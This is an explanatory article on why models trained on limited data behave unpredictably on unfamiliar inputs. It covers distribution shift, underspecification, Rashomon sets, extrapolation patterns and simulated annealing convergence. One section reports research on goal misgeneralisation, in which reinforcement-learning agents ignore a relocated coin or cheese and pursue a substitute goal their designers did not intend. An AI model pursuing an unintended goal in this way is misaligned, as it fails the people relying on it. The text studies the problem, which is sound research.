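# How randomly optimised models trained on limited data behave in unforeseen situations, and how they are validated, tested and monitored

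## Background: trained models, unfamiliar inputs and what reliability means

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer collects examples of a task, sets up a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and runs a search that tunes those numbers until the function's outputs closely match the examples. The tuned function is a trained model. In use, the model receives inputs that were not among the examples, and some differ in kind from all of them. Its developers want to predict how it will handle those inputs.

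### How training and checking work

A model might check photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for signs of bleeding. The model receives each photograph as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It combines these with adjustable numbers, called parameters, to produce a single output between 0 and 1. A high output means bleeding is likely. Before training, the parameters have arbitrary values, so the output is useless.

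For training, the developer needs photographs with known answers, which eye specialists have labelled 1 (bleeding) or 0 (none). The loss is the number that measures the model's error on these examples. One simple version takes the squared difference between output and label. If a photograph has the label 1, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 and an output of 0.2 gives a loss of 0.64. The average over all n training examples is

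L(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the i-th photograph, yᵢ its label, θ the full set of parameters and f_θ(xᵢ) the model's output. Training is a search for values of θ that make L(θ) small. For the neural networks in common use, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would lower the loss, moves all the parameters a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.

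The developer wants a low average loss over everything that the source of the photographs could supply. Nobody can compute that average from a finite collection, so training lowers the average loss over the available examples instead, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* explains. A low loss on those examples proves little by itself, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them.

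The usual check on the substitute is a held-out test. Before training, the developer sets aside a random part of the labelled photographs, then scores the finished model on them. A good score shows that the model has learned something that carries over to new photographs from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as a contract about average performance on future data from that source. The contract doesn't cover other sources, and neither do the classic theorems on learning from examples. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) points out that these theorems assume training and test examples come from the same source. The training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a validated model, including the held-out test.

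### Training distribution, support and shift

Statisticians treat the training examples, such as labelled photographs, as random draws from a source that produces some kinds more often than others. This source is called the training distribution. Its support is the set of all inputs it can produce, however rarely. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels that occur when a model is in use and those of the training distribution. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a source other than the training distribution.

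*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) gives a real example. It uses retinal photographs of 8,524 patients at three eye clinics in São Paulo, where staff took about 65% of the photographs with a Canon CR-2 camera and the rest with a Nikon NF5050. Tang trained classifiers for twelve diagnostic tasks on Canon photographs only, then tested them on held-out Canon photographs and on the Nikon ones. To save computation, Tang kept the 22.2 million parameters of an existing retinal network fixed and trained only small classifiers on its output. Tang kept all photographs of a patient in the same data split, so no classifier was tested on patients from its training data.

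For most tasks Tang reports the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For bleeding, the figure fell from 0.804 on Canon photographs to 0.569 on Nikon ones, with a margin of error (0.451 to 0.716) that includes 0.5. For diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels from diabetes, it went from 0.940 to 0.946. In the university lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes failure as "almost guaranteed" when an input is dissimilar to the training set or outside it. That is too strong as a general rule, since the change of camera hardly affected the retinopathy result. Nikon photographs could be said to resemble Canon ones in whatever matters for retinopathy, but then "similar" means something different for each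 task.

The photographs from the two cameras also differed in quality. Specialists had rated every photograph for focus, lighting, field of view and artefacts, and 18.6% of the Nikon photographs failed on at least one of these criteria, compared with 8.8% of the Canon ones. Tang could not separate the effect of the camera from that of picture quality.

Those ratings show why nobody can tell whether a single photograph is OOD by looking at it. More than 81% of the Nikon photographs passed on every count. A specialist would see them as ordinary, usable pictures, but they are all OOD for a model trained on Canon photographs. A badly framed Canon photograph looks odd but still belongs to the training distribution, where about one photograph in twenty is badly framed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between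 OOD inputs and outliers. An outlier differs strongly from other data points, but it may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, with no shift at all.

A model can be unreliable on a rare input even if the input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A classifier has a decision boundary, where its answer changes from one label to another, and engineers sometimes treat an input's distance from that boundary as a sign that the answer can be trusted. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, warn that this works only where training examples are plentiful. Where they are sparse, hardly any data determined the boundary's position, so the distance does not show whether the answer can be trusted. An unfamiliar input may therefore come from another source, or from a part of the training distribution that few or no training examples cover.

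Shifts also differ in what changes, and *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the standard names. A new camera changes the inputs but not the right answer for a given photograph (covariate shift). If a clinic starts receiving sicker patients, the proportions of the labels change (label shift). If specialists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, the meaning of the labels changes (concept shift).

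How well a developer can correct for covariate shift depends largely on whether the new inputs lie inside the support of the training distribution. Suppose dark photographs make up 1% of the training distribution and 10% of the photographs the clinic will later receive. The developer can correct for this by giving each dark photograph a weight of ten in the loss, because the correct weight is p(x)/q(x), the photograph's probability in use divided by its probability in training. If the training distribution never produces dark photographs, q(x) is zero and no weight helps, because there are no examples to apply it to.

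Researchers define "out-of-distribution" (OOD) differently. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a difference between training and deployment, and adds that the label alone does not identify what has changed. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise that definition and distinguish four kinds of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions), because people may otherwise mistake progress on one kind for progress on all. Their concern is fair when someone claims to have solved the OOD problem. The broad definition is useful for deciding whether a held-out score still applies, because any change in the data's source breaks the assumption the score relies on.

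### Accurate, robust, reliable, predictable

People who call a model "good" may mean any of four properties. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, takes its definitions of three of them from international standards.

Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. A classifier that correctly labels 95 of 100 held-out Canon photographs is accurate on Canon photographs, but the figure means little unless the reader knows which test set was used.

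Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. It is measured against the model's own performance in other circumstances, so a mediocre model can be robust. The best of Tang's retinopathy classifiers scored 0.940 on one camera and 0.946 on the other. A cruder one, which classifies each photograph by the most similar training photographs, scored 0.837 and 0.829. Each performed about equally well on both cameras, but the cruder one was clearly less accurate.

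Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) therefore argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions, and evidence. For example, someone can check the claim that, over one year, a model misses at most one in fifty bleeding eyes on Canon CR-2 photographs of adequate quality. The same model may no longer be reliable if the clinic switches to a Nikon camera.

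*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which the people around a model can anticipate key outcomes such as performance and safety. Suppose a clinic has 800 Canon photographs, 200 Nikon photographs and two models. Model A is right on every Canon photograph and wrong on every Nikon one, while model B is wrong on 200 photographs scattered randomly across both cameras. Both models are 80% accurate. Model A is unreliable on Nikon photographs but entirely predictable there, so the clinic can send them all to a specialist or, if there are only two possible answers, reverse the model's answers. With model B, staff would have to check all 1,000 photographs to find the errors.

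Several works distinguish predictability from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) does so because a failure can itself be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compares six systems with the same expected performance, 62.5%, some of which are much easier to predict than others. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Two agents can be equally accurate even if one fails on certain known tasks and the other fails at random. They use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well a system's stated confidence matches its actual success. The wider sense covers any forecast of the model's behaviour, whoever makes it and whatever evidence they use.

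Sometimes knowing how the data were collected is enough to predict that a model will fail. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a first-hand account of advising a company that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients, and had collected its healthy samples from university students. The advisers explained that a classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease, and that real patients would not differ in this way. The classifier would have been highly accurate on held-out samples but failed in practice.

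A model's output can also be repeatable without being predictable. A trained classifier with fixed parameters normally gives the same output every time it receives the same photograph, but that output is predictable only if someone could have named it without running the classifier.

### The argument in four premises

The company's advisers could foresee the failure because any well-trained classifier would have failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues, a large team mostly from Google, describe a harder case, in which equally well-trained models behave differently. Their argument reduces to four premises and a conclusion.

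1. Limited training data leave many different models about equally good.
2. A partly random search picks one of them.
3. These models behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.
4. Held-out tests give all of them nearly the same score, and so cannot reveal which one the developer has.

Therefore, a trained model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is hard to predict from the standard evidence, its training loss and held-out score.

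D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The partly random search in the second premise is called stochastic optimisation. This family of methods includes the usual training of neural networks on random batches, and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution on purpose.

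In a toy example from Aaronson and colleagues, the top-left pixel happens to be red in every photograph in a collection of cats and dogs. One rule labels each photograph by the animal it shows. A second rule does the same when the pixel is red but gives the opposite label when it is yellow. The rules agree on every training and held-out photograph, so nothing in the data excludes the second rule, though nobody seriously expects a practical system to adopt it.

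Tang's figures include a less contrived example. Classifiers graded the severity of retinopathy and were scored on their agreement with specialists' grades, where 1 is perfect. On held-out Canon photographs, a classifier built from many small decision trees scored 0.692 and a support vector machine scored 0.635, with widely overlapping margins of error. On Nikon photographs, the tree-based classifier fell to 0.527 and the support vector machine scored 0.705. A developer with only the Canon results would have had some reason to choose the tree-based classifier, which did worse on the Nikon photographs. But this example compares two methods. To support the argument, models trained by the same method would have to diverge in the same way when only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, differs.

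The problem depends less on the random search than on the other premises. If the data left only one good model, a competent search would find it and the randomness would be harmless. If all the good models agreed on unfamiliar inputs, it would not matter which of them the developer had, and if their held-out scores differed clearly, the developer could choose among them. But a search with no randomness would still return one model out of many, for reasons unconnected with unfamiliar inputs, and the developer would know no more about it. Randomness gives the developer a way to detect the problem, since a second run with another seed may return a different model.

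A model may well do the right thing on the second camera. D'Amour and colleagues claim only that the pipeline gives no assurance of this, even when a well-behaved model is among those it could return. Their conclusion also applies only to standard evidence. A stress test, which evaluates a model on inputs designed to probe a behaviour that the held-out test leaves unchecked, can provide more evidence. Tang's test on Nikon photographs exposed the trouble with bleeding, but someone first had to think of testing with a Nikon.

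## What limited training data leave undecided

The argument's first premise is that many different models fit limited training data about equally well. Data can be limited because there are too few examples, some region of possible inputs has no examples, or certain features always occur together. More examples from the same source will fix a shortage, but they cannot supply regions or combinations of features that the source never produces.

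### Gaps in the data

A simple shortage of data affects rare inputs most. If one retinal photograph in a thousand shows an unusual form of bleeding, a random collection of 1,000 photographs has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of including no examples of it. With 3,000 photographs, the chance drops to about 5%.

Examples can also be too few for the size of the model. Fitting a linear model with 1,000 weights to 200 training examples means solving 200 equations in 1,000 unknowns, so if any choice of weights fits the examples exactly, infinitely many do. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simple network of this kind, in which the first layer computes fixed random features and training adjusts only the last layer. Two such networks can have similar held-out error even though a small shift in the inputs raises the error of one far more than the other. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh,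 Kwark and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific imaging as especially prone to this problem, because examples are scarce and each pixel may carry many measurements.

Collecting more data from the same source does not help with cases that the source never includes. A clinic that treats only adults, for example, will never add images of children's eyes to its collection. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on five-digit addition. The model may fit its training data perfectly and still fail on six-digit numbers, because it has matched a pattern in five-digit sums rather than learned the rule for adding numbers of any length.

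Gaps are harder to notice when every feature is well represented but some combinations are not. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, mention image collections in which camels appear only in deserts. Someone who checks such a collection separately for camels, deserts and green fields may find plenty of each. But it has no camel in a field, so the data don't determine whether the label "camel" refers to the animal or the sand. This is also a missing region, but nobody can check every combination. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 combinations, and 10,000 photographs cover at most 1% of them. Most of these gaps are harmless, but a gap is dangerous when two features predict the label equally well in training and would predict different labels for an input that has only one of them.

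### Why data alone cannot fill a gap

Suppose a clinic's source never produces dark photographs, and either of two rules about bleeding could be true. Under rule f, a certain kind of brownish patch shows bleeding in any photograph. Under rule g, the patch shows bleeding in a bright photograph but is only a shadow in a dark one.

1. The two rules agree on every photograph that the training source can produce.
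2. The labelled training set is therefore the same whichever rule is true, however many photographs it contains.
3. A learning procedure that receives the same examples and the same seed returns the same model, h, in both cases.
4. On a dark photograph with such a patch, f and g give opposite labels, so h is wrong under one of them.

If 10% of the photographs in later use are dark and show such a patch, the error rates of h under f and under g add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them is 5% or more. This also applies when the model is chosen at random. Every training set and seed produces a model with an error rate of at least 5% under f or under g, so for at least one of these rules, the probability of an error rate of 5% or more is at least one half.

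Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this for any collection of three or more yes-or-no rules over an infinite set of inputs, where every input has some chance of turning up in use. At any input, two of any three rules must agree, because only two answers are available. Some pair of rules therefore agrees on infinitely many inputs. If the training source produces only those inputs, a learner can receive any number of different examples without meeting one that separates the two rules. For at least one possible correct rule, the learner's error then exceeds a fixed amount with probability at least one half, whatever the sample size.

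They also prove that collecting more data can in principle fix a shortage if the source gives every input some chance of appearing and there are finitely many candidate rules. A finite sample is then enough to make the error as small as the developer likes, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, even if the inputs in use have quite different frequencies from those in training. The sample may have to be enormous, since it must include the rare inputs on which the rules differ.

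The negative theorem concerns a worst case, in which an opponent chooses the gap. No opponent chooses a clinic's photographs, and the theorem is not evidence that a typical gap does harm. But it does rule out a general guarantee, so anyone who claims that a model will cope with a new kind of input needs some reason to connect the new inputs with the old ones. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls this problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

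With a strong enough assumption, limited data can determine the correct answer in every unseen case. Yang and colleagues cite a result about rules that sort strings of symbols into two classes. Suppose a simple machine, which reads one symbol at a time and has at most q internal states, can do the sorting. Then the correct labels for all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols determine the label of every longer string. If q is five, strings of up to eight symbols are enough.

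*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) compares several weaker assumptions about numerical predictions. For example, a model of electricity demand might have training data only for temperatures between 0 and 30°C. If the true curve may be any continuous function, it can take any path beyond 30°C, so the possible error has no limit. If demand never changes by more than 2 units per degree, any curve that fits the data is, at 33°C, within 6 units of its value at 30°C, so two such curves are at most 12 units apart. At 45°C they can be up to 60 units apart. In general, with a maximum slope K and a distance δ from the nearest training input, the gap between two curves is at most 2Kδ. The paper shows that, for certain kinds of shift, the extra squared error is at most the square of this gap, 4K²δ².

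A bound on the slope is therefore most useful close to the training data. If the developer can assume that the curve continues in a straight line, the data determine it everywhere. But no training example can confirm such an assumption in the region where the developer needs it, so the developer has to justify it from other sources, such as physics or experience with similar systems.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

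D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic, which has only two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. If s is the share of the population still susceptible and i the share currently infected, then

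ds/dt = −β·s·i

di/dt = β·s·i − i/D

The term β·s·i is the rate of new infections, and i/D is the rate at which people stop being infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the second equation becomes di/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)·i. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and any values of β and D that give the same rate fit the early case counts equally well.

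Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, which doubles them about once a week. The later course of the epidemic depends on the reproduction number R = βD, the number of people whom one infected person infects in a fully susceptible population. Infections peak when s has fallen to 1/R. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share infected at that moment:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln R)/R

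| Infectious period D (days) | Transmission rate β (per day) | Early growth β − 1/D (per day) | Reproduction number R | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.243 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 10% |
| 14 | 0.171 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 22% |
| 28 | 0.136 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 39% |

In a city of a million people with 100 infections on the first day, all three models give about 740 infections on day 20. The model with D = 7 peaks at about 100,000 simultaneous infections, and the model with D = 28 at about 386,000. The peaks of the two simulated curves that D'Amour and colleagues show differ even more, by orders of magnitude.

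More accurate early counts would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise. Waiting for more cases helps distinguish the models, but slowly. After 5% of the population has caught the disease, daily growth is 0.088 in the model with D = 7 and 0.093 in the model with D = 28, a difference that ordinary reporting errors could hide. A doctor who records how long patients stay infectious could distinguish the models much sooner, because those records give direct evidence about D.

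This example is easy because the model has only two parameters and the formula relating them is simple to write down. A neural network may have millions of parameters, and nobody has a list of the combinations that its training data leave undecided.

### What underspecification is, and what it is not

In D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification, F is the set of all models that a pipeline's architecture allows, for example all possible settings of a network's parameters. F* is the set of models in F whose average loss over the training distribution is close to the lowest attainable. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. In the epidemic example, F* contains every pair of β and D with the right difference. A good held-out score is evidence only that a model belongs to F*.

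Since validation is part of the pipeline, a developer can sometimes reduce underspecification without new training data. If a clinic also tests its models on Nikon photographs and rejects those that fail, it narrows the set of models it might use.

The problem can arise without neural networks or elaborate training, as it does in genetic risk scores. A genetic risk score is a weighted sum over many genetic variants that estimates a person's tendency towards some trait. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so within one population several variants may predict the trait about equally well, and a developer has to pick one from each cluster. In another population, the same variants may be less closely correlated. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that differed in these arbitrary choices and ranked them by performance in each of two populations. The rank correlation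 was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean the same order in both populations and 0 no relation between the two orders.

A developer who picked the best score in the first population would therefore know very little about its rank in the second. However, the correlation does not show how much the choice matters. If the 1,000 scores are almost equally good in the first population, their order there is largely noise, which would produce a low correlation even if the scores also differed little in the second.

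Underspecification is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones from the same source. A held-out test detects overfitting. Both problems seem to be present in networks that Oh and colleagues trained to find tumours in prostate tissue, using infrared images with ten measurements per pixel. The networks were right on 87.6% of the training images and 76.4% of the test images. The team then blurred away all spatial detail, leaving only the overall spectrum of each image, and trained again. Accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on the training images but changed by less than half a point on the test images.

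Any gain the original networks made from spatial detail was therefore overfitting, since it did not carry over to new patients. The two kinds of network had equal test scores but gave the same answer on only 84% of test images. They are not strictly products of one pipeline, because their training images differed, but a developer with only the test scores would have no grounds for choosing between them.

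Underspecification is a property of the pipeline and is present before the data change, whereas a distribution shift is a change in the data. Either can occur without the other. If a faulty lens blots out the centre of every new photograph, the data have shifted, but all the models that the pipeline could return may fail in the same way. An underspecified pipeline does little harm to average accuracy as long as the inputs still come from the training distribution.

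D'Amour and colleagues also separate underspecification from structural failure, in which a misleading feature improves held-out accuracy. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, so ink is a useful sign of cancer in photographs from their clinics. Suppose a model that ignores ink is right on 88% of held-out photographs and a model that uses it is right on 93%. Training that works as intended will select the model that uses ink, and more data from the same clinics will only make that choice more certain. The model the developer wants, which ignores ink, is therefore not in F*. The blood test whose healthy samples came from students had a similar flaw.

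When a pipeline is underspecified, the desired model scores as well as the other models the pipeline could produce, and the developer may even get it by luck. If a model that doesn't use the misleading feature would have lower held-out accuracy, the developer has to change the data or the objective. Otherwise, an additional requirement can select the better model without lowering the score. D'Amour and Heller point out that models can still behave inconsistently, even from one training run to the next, after developers have dealt with the known structural problems.

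In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several coherent accounts of one event coexist. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) defines a Rashomon set in the usual way, as all the models in F whose average loss on the sample is within a tolerance ε of the best. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses test data instead and compares each model with a satisfactory reference model. Either way the set closely resembles F*, but it may contain models that no training run would return, while underspecification concerns those that the pipeline could return. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) adds that listing the whole set is generally infeasible.

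Predictive multiplicity is disagreement between such models about individual cases. It matters even in familiar situations, because a defendant may receive a high risk score from one model and a low one from another, equally accurate model. According to research reviewed in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), predictions vary most near decision boundaries, and the variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups.

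On familiar inputs, accuracy limits how often models can disagree. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each has an error rate of 5%, they disagree on at most 10% of cases. This limit does not apply outside the support of the training distribution, where two models with perfect held-out scores could disagree on every input.

### An agent that ran past the coin

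In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts the agent so that its actions earn more reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game for studying such agents. The character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

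Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated versions of the level, too varied for an agent to succeed by memorising a route. They then placed the coin at random. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The team uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal its designers did not intend.

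The number of coins collected is a poor measure of how much the coin influences the agent. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The paper suggests that the trained agent may owe its small advantage to avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence.

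In every training level, heading for the coin earned the same reward as heading for the right-hand end, so both ways of playing belonged to F*. The agents nevertheless behaved consistently across several seeds, possibly because "keep going right" is easier to learn than "find the coin". A developer who compared training runs would therefore have had no warning that the data left the goal undecided.

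Even "the right-hand end" was ambiguous, because a wall stood there in training and an agent might have learned to run to the wall or simply to run right. Langosco and colleagues built levels where the character could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through to the other side every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so the same training had produced two different substitutes for the coin within one system.

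When coins were placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to cope with coins anywhere. Although that training set had no coins in the left or middle part of a level, it was enough that the coin and the end of the level no longer always occurred together.

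Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze, a task that needed more variety in the training data. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when they moved it elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, but the mouse kept relying on location until that region was quite large. A developer could not have worked out in advance from the two games how much variety each one required.

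*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that rare counterexamples may not be enough to rule out a wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels distinguishes the intended goal from its substitute. An agent that pursues the substitute everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most one point on each of these, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Training usually stops short of the optimum. If it can end with any agent whose score is within ε of the best possible, it may end with this one whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if 1% of levels distinguish the goals and ε is 0.02, the agent with the wrong goal scores within the tolerance.

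The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and the 2% result for CoinRun shows that training can avoid it even without a guarantee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating training on the levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible score. This provably prevents the failure if optimisation is ideal, and it helped in their experiments, though not in every case. The method also requires that the separating levels are available for training and that their rewards are correct.

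In some cases the correct behaviour is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training data fitted both the goal of reaching a line and the goal of reaching something yellow, so whether the agent failed depends on which goal the designers wanted.

### Regular patterns of extrapolation

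The impossibility argument assumes that a learner could return anything outside the support of the training distribution. One objection is that real networks extrapolate in regular ways, and there is good evidence that they do.

Xu and colleagues study networks built from ReLU units, a common component that passes on positive inputs and otherwise outputs zero. They prove that as the input moves away from the origin in any fixed direction, the output of such a network approaches a straight line. The proof covers an idealised case, with two layers, infinite width and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs almost as soon as the inputs left the training range.

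Suppose a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1, and outside that range continues in a straight line with the slope the curve has at the edge. At x = 3 it predicts 5 instead of 9, and at x = 10 it predicts 19 instead of 100. The error is large, but anyone who knows that the network continues in a straight line can foresee it.

The extrapolation is correct only if the true function is also linear. Even then, Xu and colleagues' guarantee requires training data that extend in every direction from the origin. Errors outside the training range were much larger when one input had the same value in all the training examples, or when some inputs were always positive or always negative. A network can't learn the effect of an input that never varies in its training data. The output may be known to follow a straight line, but the slope of that line is still uncertain in exactly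 the directions where the data have gaps.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks that process images and text: as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs tend to drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best answer the network could give without using the input. For a classifier, it corresponds to the proportions of the labels in the training set. The trend appeared across eight datasets, three loss functions and several architectures. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so constants built into the network increasingly determined the output.

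The finding that outputs level off and the finding that they follow a sloping line don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies test different kinds of unfamiliar input. Xu and colleagues use ever larger input values, while Kang and colleagues mostly use noisy, rotated or redrawn pictures, whose pixel values need not be larger than those in the training data. Anyone using either pattern to forecast a model's outputs has to know which kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

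Kang and colleagues show how a developer can use the drift. They trained networks to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common labels, a blind guess gets an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best single response to use for every picture is to decline. As the pictures became noisier, these networks declined more often. Standard classifiers, which are not trained with the option to decline, kept naming a label.

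The objection refutes the idea that a network's behaviour outside the support is arbitrary. But Kang and colleagues report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead a network, and they cannot fully explain when the drift occurs. The tendency to drift also grows as inputs become less familiar, so it helps least with inputs that differ only slightly from the training data. In the levels with a displaced coin, for example, only the coin's position was new, and the agents played as competently as before.

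A predictable output can also be dangerous. If 5% of the eye photographs used to train a clinic's classifier show bleeding, the constant output that minimises squared loss is 0.05. A photograph so strange that the classifier can extract almost no information from it would then tend to score near 0.05, which staff would read as a healthy eye.

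## Simulated annealing: what the search guarantees and what it leaves to chance

The second premise of the argument is that a partly random search picks one of the many models that fit the data. Simulated annealing is a good first example because its rule is short and mathematicians have proved where it ends up in the long run. In metallurgy, annealing means heating a metal and cooling it slowly so that its atoms settle into an orderly, low-energy arrangement. In the 1980s, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, and separately Černý, turned this idea into a method for minimising any numerical function. When that function is the loss L(θ) on a set of training examples, the method trains a model.

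### The rule

The simplest random search changes the parameters a little, keeps the change if the loss falls and undoes it if the loss rises. It gets stuck at the first local minimum it reaches, a setting that no small change improves even though better settings exist elsewhere. Annealing can escape because it sometimes accepts a worse setting.

1. Start from any parameters θ and a high temperature T.
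2. Propose a small random change to θ, and compute d, the amount by which it would raise the loss.
3. If d is zero or negative, accept the change.
4. If d is positive, accept the change with probability exp(−d/T), and otherwise keep the old θ.
5. Lower T slightly and go back to step 2.

The temperature, T, is only a number in the program. A change that raises the loss by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at T = 1, an 8% chance at T = 0.2 and a 0.7% chance at T = 0.1. Because T falls during the run, the search ranges widely at first and later accepts almost only changes that lower the loss.

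An example adapted from *A Tutorial Survey of Theory and Applications of Simulated Annealing* (Hajek, 1985) has three settings in a row: a, c and b, with losses of 0, 2 and 1. A search that starts at b and accepts only improvements stays there, because it can reach a only through c. Annealing at temperature T accepts a proposed move from b to c with probability exp(−1/T), which is 37% at T = 1 but about one in 22,000 at T = 0.1.

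### Where the search ends up

Suppose the temperature stays constant and the search proposes every change as readily as its reverse. Over a long run, the share of time it spends at each setting approaches the Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics:

π_T(θ) = exp(−L(θ)/T) / Z_T

Z_T is the sum of exp(−L(θ)/T) over all settings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-setting example, the search at T = 1 spends 67% of its time at a, 24% at b and 9% at c. At T = 0.2, it spends 99.3% of its time at a.

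At a very low temperature, the search would therefore almost always give the right answer if it had time to reach the Gibbs distribution. But at low temperatures it hardly ever leaves a local minimum, so reaching that distribution can take extremely long. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) explains that gradual cooling is an attempt to avoid this problem.

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, proved that sufficiently slow cooling leads the search to the lowest possible loss. Their search adjusted the pixels of a noisy image instead of the parameters of a model. Let N be the number of adjustable values and Δ the difference between the highest and lowest possible loss. If the temperature falls to zero but at step t is never below NΔ/log t, the probability that the search is at a setting with the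 lowest possible loss approaches 1, and all such settings become equally likely.

Hajek later proved exactly how slow the cooling has to be in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988). The depth of a local minimum is the smallest rise in loss that the search must accept to reach a lower loss, so setting b has a depth of 1. Let d* be the greatest depth of any local minimum that is not a global one. With the schedule T(t) = c/log(1 + t), the search converges to the lowest loss if and only if c is at least d*.

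At step t, the chance of escaping a minimum of depth d is about exp(−d/T), which is about t^(−d/c) under the schedule T = c/ln t. If c equals d, the chance is about 1/t. Added up over all steps, these chances grow without limit, so the search eventually escapes. If c is half of d, the chance is about 1/t², and a search still trapped at step 100 has about a 1% chance of ever escaping.

### Why practitioners cool faster

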